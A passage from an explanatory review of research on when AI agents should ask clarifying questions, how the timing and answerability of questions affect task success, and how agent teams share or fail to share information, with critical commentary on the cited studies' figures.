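The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which an agent can usually work out from the code. DeepSeek asked for file locations in 31% of issues. It solved 13% of the issues where it obtained them and 5% of the others. Sonnet 4 asked in only 12% of issues, and its success rates were closer together, at 67% and 61%. Qwen did slightly worse when it had the locations (52% against 55%), because it tended to search for the files again anyway. (Elsewhere the paper puts overall success for both Sonnet 4 and Qwen below 50%, which does not fit these figures.)

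The agents chose when to ask, so other differences between the issues may explain part of these gaps. Still, whether a question is unnecessary seems to depend on the agent as well as the task. A weak agent may benefit from asking for a file that a stronger one would find in seconds.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It asked 4.0 questions per issue, compared with Qwen's 6.0, and obtained almost as much information, by a measure based on how much the answers changed the meaning of the task description. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Qwen couldn't explore first. It had ignored milder prompts, so the researchers required it to ask its questions before doing anything else.

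#### Questions that matter and that users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) later studied which missing details matter most in software issues. They removed different kinds of information from issues and gave 700 of the incomplete versions to a coding agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full issues to 23.7%. They fitted a model that predicts success from the kinds of information present, and calculated how much each kind contributed to the prediction on average across different combinations (its Shapley value).

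They used these estimates to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for the coding agent before it starts work. The table gives the training weight of each kind of information and the share of GPT-5's and CLARITI's questions that were about it.

| Missing information | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and symptoms | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
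| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps that reproduce the fault | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also argue that the details users most often omit are not the ones that matter most, but their figures conflict. The text says that 65% of seriously incomplete issues lack expected behaviour and 33% lack error information, while a table in the same paper reverses these figures. If the table is correct, error information is both the most often omitted detail and the one ranked most important.

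A question about an important detail is still useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as an error message, a version number, or the output of a command they could run. Unanswerable ones asked about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run. This measure is approximate because a real user may know more or less than the full issue contains.

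When the coding agent worked on 250 incomplete issues, CLARITI's questions led to about the same success as GPT-5's, with 41% fewer questions.

| Before starting work | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| Questions from GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Questions from CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

GPT-5 and CLARITI differed by only three issues in how many they resolved, so CLARITI's advantage is that it saves the user time by asking fewer questions. Only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable, so CLARITI got roughly one usable answer per issue and GPT-5 nearly two. This suggests that the answers CLARITI received were more useful on average.

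When the researchers trained CLARITI without a reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate for asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent's work. But the share of answerable questions had dropped only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano solved 29.6% of issues with the same 34% share. Something else about the questions from this version of CLARITI probably contributed to the decline.

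#### Comparing the results of each reading

The weights in the table apply to software issues, and other tasks, such as writing a quarterly report, will have different gaps. A more general method is to work out what the agent would produce under each reading of the request and ask only if the results differ. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes doing this for software by automatically searching for unusual cases in which two plausible readings of the requirements call for different behaviour. *CONTRA* (2026) generates a broad set of possible questions, then checks whether they concern a real difference in the program's behaviour before choosing which to ask.

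The reporting agent could do the same by calculating revenue for both quarters. If the user only wants to know whether revenue rose, and it rose in both, the agent doesn't need to ask. If the totals will appear in a published table, it should ask. This method applies the value calculation without exact probabilities, but the agent has to think of both readings, and producing both results may take a lot of work.

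Even recent agents choose their questions poorly. In *PersonaCUABench*, which includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were not about any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been reasonable, since agents often asked for confirmation when users wanted to review an action first. But on information-finding tasks, asking about an omitted requirement led the agent to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases, whereas agents met these requirements 61% of the time when the original request included them.

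The size of the possible harm matters too. For users with little time, Huang and colleagues rank permissions first, the intended result second, and the information needed to produce it third. They did not test this order, but an agent with several questions could reasonably follow it.

### Asking before the work depends on the answer

An answer loses value as the agent builds on its own guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit on the value of information at time *t*:

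VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(0) is the value of the answer before work begins. *C*(*t*) is the agent's commitment, the share of the work that already depends on the missing information and the agent can't undo.

Suppose the quarterly report takes 20 steps. The first five, such as opening the folder and reading last year's report, are the same for either quarter, and the other 15 depend on which quarter the agent picks. A reliable answer is worth 0.6 at the start, as in the earlier example. After those five steps, *C* is still 0 and the answer can still be worth 0.6. After nine of the dependent steps, *C* is 9/15, or 0.6, and the answer is worth at most 0.24.

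This example measures commitment against all the work that depends on the answer. Gulati and colleagues define it as the share of actions taken so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, this would make *C* equal to 1 if the first action depended on that information, and every later answer would be worthless. The limit also assumes that the agent can't redo its work. An agent can usually recalculate a table, so it may still produce the right report after a late answer, though this takes extra time.

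The researchers expected some kinds of information to lose value faster than others as the agent works. Information about the goal should lose value quickly because the goal shapes almost everything the agent does, and so should background context. An input, such as the name of a data source, affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by exploring. A constraint the agent learns about late can conflict with work it has already done.

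#### Supplying answers at different points

To test these predictions, Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete tasks from the collection by Pu and colleagues: 36 tool-use tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, 30 office tasks and 18 code repairs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks.

The agents could not ask questions. Instead, they received a message with the missing detail, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the same model normally needed with complete instructions. The agents also attempted every task with complete instructions and with no added information. There were three attempts per condition and over 6,000 runs in total. The figures below are the proportion of model-task pairs in which at least one of the three attempts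 succeeded.

| Tasks and missing information | Cases | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
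| Office, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Office, input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Code repair, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The clearest pattern is for goals on MCP-Atlas. An answer 10% of the way through the task restored almost all of the lost performance, while an answer at 70% did not help. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% answer nearly always came after a single action, and the 30% answer after one to six. One task required the agent to export data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without the answer, all three models described produced JSON, a format mainly for programs, when the user wanted CSV. By the halfway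 point, two of them had to discard three to five actions and start again.

Answers about inputs on MCP-Atlas also lost value with delay, but the evidence that they stayed useful until halfway through the task is weak. Success was 0.36 when the answer came at the halfway point and 0.33 with no answer, a difference of about one case out of 28. In the researchers' significance tests, answers about inputs gave no reliable improvement at any timing. Answers about goals and constraints helped reliably up to 30% of the way through, and only in tasks that agents had consistently failed without the missing detail.

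In the code repairs, by contrast, supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code once it knows what the user wants. But some repairs took only one action on average, so all five messages arrived at the same point, which makes timing appear to matter less. In the office tasks, agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing could hardly make a difference.

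The number of cases is also uncertain. The paper assigns each combination of model and task to one kind of information, so three models and 18 code repairs should give at most 54 cases. But its published counts for these repairs, including 12 cases of missing context, add up to 88. Some combinations must have been counted more than once, so the results rest on less independent evidence than the table suggests.

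#### Whether late answers do harm

Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer, but their results for constraints contradict this. In the code repairs, agents that received a constraint 90% of the way through had a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never received it. On MCP-Atlas, the constraint made almost no difference at any point, but complete instructions didn't help either. No agent completed an office task with a missing constraint under any condition.

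Late answers can still cause problems in individual runs. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that all figures had to be in thousands, and those that tried to convert the finished figures sometimes introduced rounding errors, which lowered their partial scores. The lowest result for a late input, 0.25 on MCP-Atlas against 0.33 with no answer, might reflect a similar effect or chance. An agent that discovers a serious gap late should usually still ask, then check how much of its earlier work the answer affects.

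Late answers also waste work, even when the task succeeds. In the office tasks, the share of actions taken before the answer that did not appear in a run with complete instructions rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because an action such as listing the tables in a database can be useful even if a fully informed agent would have skipped it.

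#### When agents choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide for themselves when to ask, in 300 sessions on seven office tasks.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none | not given |

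The agents were told that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it, so a lack of encouragement does not explain these low rates. Gemini 3 Flash did ask about some office tasks from the same collection when Pu and colleagues tested it, so the set-up may be why it asked no questions here.

The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. If clarifying a goal is only worthwhile in the first 10% of the work, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask late. But that window comes from the MCP-Atlas tasks, whereas the free sessions used office tasks, where supplying the goal early had no measurable benefit. The sessions show that agents tend to ask midway, but it is unclear how much this hurts their performance on these tasks. Sonnet 4.5 asked later and less often than GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often, though the models differ in many other ways.

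#### Looking, asking, then building

*SWE-Clar* (October 2026) found that agents did better when they settled questions before building. The agents wrote new software for a simulated client whose requirements were incomplete. In one condition, the agent read the client's materials, asked its questions and then wrote the program without further contact. In the other, it could alternate between asking and coding. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked everything first, and 7 succeeded only when it could keep asking. With another model, the numbers were 29 and 3. Agents may have confused old assumptions with new requirements when answers arrived during coding. If so, an agent that has to ask later should update its written requirements and plan before it continues.

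Reading files before asking takes time, but in the commitment model it doesn't reduce the value of an answer, because the agent hasn't yet built anything on a guess. The best time to ask is usually after a short search, just before the first step that would depend on which interpretation of the request is right. An agent can apply that rule without knowing how long the task will take, which it would need to know to tell when it was 10% done. For the quarterly report, it would ask after reading last year's report and before adding up any months.

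*When Should AI Agents Ask?* considers agents with several separate tasks, where one task can continue while another waits for an answer. This makes asking at once more attractive, because waiting holds up less work. The reporting agent could meanwhile write the section on staff numbers, if that section covers the whole year.

Some gaps in an agent's guidance appear only after it has been working for months. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* gives the example of an agent that has handled thousands of refunds under $100 and then receives its first request for a four-figure sum. Its earlier cases offer no clear guidance, so it should ask before paying. The paper recommends that when nobody is available to answer, the agent take only actions it can reverse, such as working on a copy of the files, so that an answer the next morning can still change the result.

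## Asking a partner who holds information the agent lacks

An agent that needs a fact may be working with a partner that already has it. The partner can volunteer the fact, which saves a message, but only if it can tell what the agent needs.

Suppose one agent has a repair manual with 64 entries of 20 words each, and another has read an error code on a broken machine. If the manual holder has to write first, without knowing the code, it must send all 64 entries (1,280 words) to be sure of including the right one. If the other agent first asks about its code, the manual holder knows which entry to send and can reply in 20 words. If both agents could see the code from the start, the manual holder could send the right entry without being asked.

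Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested a simplified version with three small open models, two Qwen and one Gemma. Each manual listed 16 or 64 error codes and whether each one required service, and messages could total at most 64 tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When a simple program that didn't know the code sent as many entries as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. The right entry got through in only 29 cases, so much of that score came from guessing between yes and no. When everyone knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so the conversation had no benefit beyond sharing the code.

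The advantage of asking grows with the size of the manual. Sending all 64 yes-or-no entries takes 64 bits, while asking about one entry takes 7 bits, 6 to name its code and 1 for the answer. With 128 entries, sending them all takes 128 bits, while asking about one takes 8.

Asking is unnecessary if the whole manual is short enough to send. Chu and Shen also tried a compact code that packs four entries into each character, so a 64-entry manual took about 30 tokens, including the error code. Without asking a question, the larger Qwen model then answered all 50 cases it tried. Twenty words of prose can't be compressed that much, so a question would still save most of the message in the original example, though it might not save computation. In the 64-token test, asking took three calls to the model instead of one, and the larger Qwen model used about 12,200 tokens per case instead of 4,700.

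### Sending the right facts

Chu and Shen distinguish three ways communication can fail. Agents may exchange something that doesn't contain the answer (a failure of sufficiency), leave out the relevant fact (selection), or receive the fact and misuse it (utilization).

Messages can all be accurate and still be insufficient. Suppose the agent writing the quarterly report knows that the user wants April to June, and its partner knows which months the figures cover. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the figures match the request. If they share only that estimate, neither learns anything. If one says "April to June" and the other says "January to March", they learn that the figures cover the wrong months. The reporting agent should therefore ask for the fact ("Which months does this column cover?") rather than an opinion ("Are you sure these figures are right?").

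The information lost by exchanging probabilities is

Δ = H(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − H(*Y* | *S*, *U*)

where *Y* is the correct answer, *S* is what all the agents know, *P* is the set of probabilities they report, and *U* is the set of private facts behind those reports. H is the uncertainty that remains, measured as entropy. In the example, the probabilities leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the facts leave none, so the loss is 1 bit, which is everything there was to find out. In one test, agents had to decide whether a product met the requirements of an order. Combining their probabilities, which were exactly right for both Qwen models, gave the correct answer in 44 of 60 cases. Sending the specifications gave it in all 60.

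When each agent has independent evidence about the same thing, an agent only needs to ask its partners for their probabilities. Suppose three agents monitor a machine. All of them see an inspection that makes a fault 75% likely, or odds of 3 to 1, and each has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. If every sensor indicates a fault, each agent arrives at odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, or 97%, the same answer a single agent with all the evidence would reach.

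The models often chose badly when they had to volunteer facts. In the manual test, the message had room for about seven entries, but the smaller Qwen model sent 2.8 on average and the larger one 4.9, partly because the instructions advised sending no more than five. The smaller model included the right entry in 10 of 100 cases and the larger one in 19, compared with 29 for the program that filled the available space.

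Gemma left the error code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges, nearly always because the agent that knew the code sent an empty message. It answered 35 cases correctly when it could ask first and 37 when the program sent entries blindly, so being able to ask did not improve its accuracy. It answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry arrived. The smaller Qwen model sometimes left out the code too. It made 18 errors in the tests where agents took turns, all in cases where the code was missing, and in 17 of them it gave the wrong answer with complete certainty. In these cases, the agent silently assumed an answer when it could have had the right one.

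A short, relevant reply can be easier to use than a whole manual, as well as quicker to send. When the larger Qwen model received the code and a compressed manual of 1,024 entries, it gave the wrong answer in 3 of 25 cases, even though it had the right information. It got all 25 right when it had eight times as much room to reason, and also when it asked for the one entry it needed.

### Volunteering, asking or both

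Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, compared asking for information with volunteering it in a puzzle. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin in each corner and must sort objects into the right bins. Each agent can reach only its own side and the middle of the table, and each knows some placement rules that the other doesn't, such as which two objects belong in the same bin. Moving an object, asking a question and sharing a rule each take one turn.

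The researchers trained small models on solved games under four conditions, in which agents could volunteer rules, ask about them, do both or do neither. Agents that could only ask could still answer their partner's questions. Each pair then played 300 new games. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which reasoned in writing before each turn in every row except the last.

| What both agents could do | Games solved | Turns, relative to the best solution | Games solved with verifier | Turns with verifier |
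|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer and ask | 58.7% | 1.87 | 89.3% | 1.52 |
| Ask only | 56.7% | 1.42 | 82.7% | 1.25 |
| Volunteer only | 37.0% | 1.70 | 65.3% | 1.52 |
| Neither | 38.3% | 2.16 | 54.3% | 1.82 |
| Neither, no written reasoning | 84.7% | 2.08 | 94.3% | 1.68 |

Agents that could only ask for information solved more games in fewer turns than agents that could only volunteer it. They also solved more in 11 of the 12 comparisons that Peng and colleagues made across three models, with and without written reasoning and the verifier. An agent that volunteers information has to guess what its partner doesn't know, and these agents guessed badly. When they could only volunteer, 79% of the rules they shared were redundant, compared with less than 1% when they shared rules only in reply to a question.

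Letting agents volunteer information as well as ask for it made little difference to success without the verifier and raised it by about 7 percentage points with the verifier, but the games took more turns. Judging by the published error rates, agents that could do both asked questions in about 2% of their turns and shared rules in about 23%. Agents that could only ask did so in about 10% of their turns. The models learned from example games, so these proportions may partly reflect the examples.

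The verifier is a program that checks up to four actions proposed by the agent and picks the first one that passes. It rejects physically impossible moves, repetitive messages, and placements that conflict with what the agent already knows. It also works out what the known rules imply, such as that A and C belong in the same row if each belongs in the same row as B. The verifier raised success by 10 to 40 percentage points in every condition without giving the agent any of its partner's rules, so many failures must have come from misusing information the agent already had. For the agents that could both volunteer information and ask for it, the share of moves that misapplied a rule fell from 38% to 20%.

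The silent agents in the last row did best. They solved the puzzle largely by trial and error, which works here because a rejected placement uses up only one turn. This fits the earlier calculation, in which guessing first makes sense if mistakes are easy to notice and correct.

Silent agents can also be hard to work with. Thirty people played 360 games with the trained agents, all of which used the verifier. They solved 92% of games with agents that could volunteer information and ask for it, and 91% with silent agents, in about 19 turns either way. But the silent agents had nearly twice as many placements rejected (3.6 per game against 1.9), and people found them the most confusing. People also tried to communicate with them about three times per game but never got a reply.

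When one agent could only ask and the other could only volunteer information, they solved 41% of games with the verifier, fewer than pairs in which both agents could only ask or both could only volunteer. The agent that could only volunteer never asked anything, so its partner never got to share what it knew. An agent that speaks only when asked needs a partner that can ask. The partner must also reply, which the coding agents in *CooperBench* did not always do.

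### Working with an unfamiliar partner

The agents in the puzzle had learned to describe the table in the same way. Agents from different developers may not share a way of describing things, and can misunderstand each other even when they exchange information freely.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Collaboration Gap* with 32 models and 6-by-6 mazes. Each model first worked alone with a full map, then alone with two partial maps that together showed the whole maze. Finally, it worked with a copy of itself, each with one partial map. The pair had to agree on every move, and nobody told them how to describe positions.

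About half the models solved nearly every maze when working alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when still alone but given two partial maps, so most could combine the information when they held all of it. Almost every model did significantly worse in a pair than alone. The table shows some of the paired results, where progress is the average share of the route to the goal that the pair completed.

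| Model, paired with its own copy | Progress | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-5 had almost no difficulty, and Davidson and colleagues attribute its few failures to the grading software. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have little trouble with mazes of this size. The comparison between working alone and in pairs is also somewhat unfair, because a model working alone could review its route before submitting it, whereas a pair carried out each move as soon as both agents agreed. The agents also had instructions to hurry because the game was timed, which may have discouraged them from checking that they understood each other.

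In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same squares in either order, so the agents seemed to agree until they discussed other squares. Asking "Is the first number the row?" would have settled the order. Agents can also use a term like "Q1" without noticing that they mean different things by it.

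The opening message seems to matter a great deal. In one example, o3 began by describing its map, setting out a coordinate system, asking for the squares it couldn't see and proposing what to do next. GPT-4.1 mini only explained what the symbols on the map meant. Together, the two models solved 52% of the mazes when o3 wrote first and 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 partly copied its partner's style and no longer tried to establish the whole map.

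Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the opening message to a weaker model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of that model. The two weaker agents did substantially better than they had without o3's opening. When two weaker agents started the conversation and o3 replaced one of them partway through, the later o3 took over, the less it helped. These results are a reason to settle the meaning of terms in the first messages.

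Pairs that did more to establish a shared map also made more progress, with a correlation of 0.69 across 53 pairings. Stronger models tend to do more of this. The researchers tried to account for model strength, but other differences between the models may still explain part of the correlation. The test in which o3 wrote only the first message is better evidence that the opening itself helps.

#### Knowing what the partner intends

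Two agents may agree about the state of a task without either knowing what the other will do next. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four simulated tasks based on research into human teams. DayTrader is an investment game, Shape Factory involves trading parts, Hidden Profile is a group decision, and Map Task has one agent guide another along a route. The simulations used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 and Llama 4.

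After every action, they asked each agent about the current situation or the shared aim, what its partners were trying to do, and its own plan. They then measured how similar the agents' answers were in meaning. A score of 1 would mean the answers were equivalent by this measure.

| Task | Partners' intentions | State of the task | Own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Profile | 0.856 | 0.912 | 0.889 |
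| Map Task | 0.787 | 0.840 | 0.764 |
| Shape Factory | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.868 |
| DayTrader | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.902 |

In all four tasks, agents' answers about their partners' intentions were less similar than their answers about the task. The difference was tiny in DayTrader, where agents mostly choose between two investments, and larger in tasks where they held private information. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents find a partner's intentions harder to agree on than the task.

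These scores are weak evidence of misunderstanding, however, because they measure whether the agents' answers are similar, not whether they are accurate. In Map Task, the guide should say that its partner is trying to draw the route, and the partner should say that the guide is trying to give directions. Two agents that understand each other perfectly would therefore give different answers. A better test would compare what one agent thinks its partner will do with the partner's own plan.

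The conversations provide more direct evidence. In one, Llama 4 told its partner to continue south to the area near a stone wall, without checking whether the partner could identify the wall. In another version of the task, the guide could watch the route as its partner drew it. With standard instructions, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 0.52 to 0.98, but Qwen3.6's fell from 0.52 to 0.23. An agent that can see its partner's work may be able to correct a misunderstanding without asking about it.

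### When nobody knows there is something to ask

The agent with the error code knows what it is missing, but members of a group may not. In a task that psychologists call a hidden profile, the group has to combine facts that are each known to only one member to find the right answer, and the facts that everyone knows point to the wrong one. Each member therefore seems to know enough to decide without asking.

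Suppose three agents are choosing a supplier. All three know of three advantages of supplier A and one advantage of supplier B. Each also knows of one more advantage of B that the others don't know about. Each agent counts three points for A and two for B, so they all prefer A. If they pooled what they know, B would win four to three.

Discussion doesn't reliably solve this, because a fact that several members know has more chances to come up. If each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows, a fact known to all three comes up 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. All three of B's hidden advantages come up in the same discussion less than 3% of the time. Human groups show the same bias towards shared information, and repeating it can make their early preference seem better supported.

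Li, Naito and Shirado built *HiddenBench*, a collection of 65 such tasks, to test whether groups of language models do the same. According to Chu and Shen, groups with the facts split among their members were right 30.1% of the time across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The groups therefore failed mostly because they didn't share or use what their members knew. More capable models were not reliably better at doing so.

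An agent in this position doesn't know that B has hidden advantages, so it can't ask about them specifically. It can ask an open question, such as "What do you know about either supplier that nobody has mentioned?" The earlier value calculation supports asking only if the agent believes its partners may hold different facts. If it assumes they know only what it knows, it expects to learn nothing from asking. A developer can at least tell the agents that each has private information.

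#### Letting a controller decide when to ask

A separate program can also monitor the discussion and decide when the group needs to ask for more evidence. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe such a controller in *Consilience*. After every message, each agent states how likely it thinks each answer is, and the controller scores the discussion on six measures: how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how repetitive the last message was, how much new evidence that message added, how long the discussion is, and whether the group seems to be agreeing too early.

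One version of the controller uses fixed rules to choose what to do next. If the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, it has an agent challenge the leading answer. If agents disagree strongly, it asks one to explain its view. If the messages are repetitive or uninformative, it requests a relevant fact that nobody has shared. In other cases, it invites a quiet agent to contribute what it knows.

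The controller sends challenges and requests for explanation to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average, and requests for evidence to the agent that has said least. In the supplier example, all three agents would begin by favouring A and repeating its advantages. The controller would detect the early agreement and have one of them challenge it. If the discussion stayed repetitive, the controller would ask the agent that had said least for an unshared fact, which would bring out one of B's advantages.

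These are sensible rules of thumb, but an agent may be quiet because it has nothing to add, and the rule for choosing whom to ask doesn't account for the partner's reliability. The earlier calculation showed that an unreliable answer may be worth nothing.

Babu and colleagues add a statistical check on each of the controller's choices. They combine the six measures into one score and define an action's regret as how much worse its resulting score is than that of the best available action. They then use practice discussions to set a limit that the controller's regret should stay within at a chosen rate. With 99 practice discussions and a target of 90%, the limit is the 90th smallest regret. If the practice discussions are representative, the regret of a new choice in the same round will stay within the limit at least 90% of the time. When the controller proposes an action whose regret exceeds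 the limit, the system takes the best-scoring action instead.

The guarantee applies only to this score, so the group can still reach the wrong answer. Agreement improves two of the measures even when the group agrees on the wrong supplier, although the measures of new evidence and early agreement are meant to counteract this. The check also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to simulate every action and the agents' responses to calculate the regret of one. After that, it could just choose the best-scoring action every time.

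Babu and colleagues report that, across 12 models, the groups decided more accurately and communicated more efficiently than with fixed turns or unstructured discussion. They sometimes did better than groups in which every agent had all the facts from the start. Finding missing facts can't explain that advantage, so the challenges and explanations may also have improved how the agents reasoned.

#### Questions that reveal private information

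*Consilience* puts every message on a transcript that all the agents can read. This helps the agents pool their evidence, but it works poorly when some facts are confidential, because an agent can't answer one partner without telling the others. A developer can avoid this by sending each question only to the agent likely to know the answer and letting that agent withhold details the asker doesn't need.

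A question can also reveal sensitive information. An agent has to disclose its error code to get the right entry from the manual. If the code is confidential, it may be safer to request the whole manual and look up the entry privately, even though the reply is 64 times as long. Often the agent can leave out the sensitive part. For example, the reporting agent can ask which months a column covers without mentioning that the report will be used to decide on redundancies.

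## Finding unasked and unanswered questions in teams of agents

In the tests with repair manuals and mazes, researchers decided which facts each agent held, so they knew which question each one should ask. A developer whose team of agents has just failed has only the record of messages, actions and finished work. Suppose that in the record for the quarterly report, the partner writes "Q1 totals attached" and the reporting agent answers "Thanks, adding them now". The report then shows January-to-March totals under the heading "April to June". Neither message is false, and the developer has to work out that one of the agents should have asked a question.

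### How often researchers find a missing question

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to count such cases in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Their taxonomy, MAST, divides the failures of agent teams into 14 kinds. One is failing to ask for clarification, where an agent acts on a wrong assumption that it could have asked about. Correct guesses aren't counted as failures of this kind.

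The analysis involved six experts and covered seven popular frameworks for running teams of agents. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model, used as an automatic judge, agreed with people at 0.77. The resulting collection has 1,642 records. Both agreement figures cover the whole taxonomy, so annotators may have agreed less about missing questions than about other failures, such as repeated steps.

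Failing to ask accounts for 6.8% of the failures. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so this is apparently a share of all the labels rather than of the failed runs. If a failed run had three labels on average, as many as 20% of failed runs could contain an unasked question. But asking wouldn't have prevented all of those failures, because some of the runs had other faults that were enough to make them fail.

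Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, labelled 3,211 failed debates. In these debates, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The percentages below are instead shares of debates, and a debate could receive several labels.

| Label | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor or moderator gave weak oversight or asked the wrong questions | 348 | 10.8% |
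| Agents interpreted the task or its terms differently | 98 | 3.1% |
| An agent didn't clearly share relevant information | 29 | 0.9% |

No label covers a question that one debater should have asked another. Such cases would most likely fall under the last two rows, which together cover at most 4% of the failed debates. The first row covers more debates, but it includes supervisors that failed to enforce checks or lost track of corrections, and many of the debates had no supervisor that could ask anything.

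Debates probably make missing questions look rarer than they are in other teams. The agents all work on the same question and can read each other's reasoning, so a difference in interpretation tends to become visible. Pitre and colleagues found that agents corrected such differences more easily than they recovered from premature agreement. The researchers also caution that their debates don't fully represent software development or other work in which agents interact mainly through files and tools.

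Some of the failures came from missing evidence rather than poor communication. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Without retrieval, a debater could have asked its teammates for the missing fact, but none of them had the documents either.

### Why an absent question is hard to label

An annotator can quote an unanswered question from the record. To show that an agent should have asked a question but didn't, the annotator has to establish that the agent lacked a fact, that someone could have supplied it, that the agent had reason to suspect a gap, and that the answer would have changed the work. In the quarterly report, the mismatched heading shows that the agent lacked a fact and that the answer would have changed the work. The partner's database query, if the harness saved it,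 would show that the partner could have supplied the fact. Whether the reporting agent had reason to suspect a gap depends on whether it had seen that the company uses two calendars, and perhaps on reasoning that the record doesn't include.

The same gap can also fit more than one label. The partner should have written the months next to its totals, and the reporting agent should have asked for them. An annotator will record either withheld information or a missing question, depending on which agent they blame. Cemri and colleagues classify a case with a missed question as "information withholding", so their 6.8% depends partly on which agent the annotators held responsible.

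A newer taxonomy, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), separates some of these cases for agents that keep their information private. One category is a misdirected request, which is closest to MAST's failure to ask for clarification. Another is filing the work while a request is still outstanding, which is closest to MAST's premature termination. The distinction helps in choosing a repair. An agent that asks the wrong partner needs to know who holds which information, and an agent that files too early needs to wait, so telling either to ask more would do little good.

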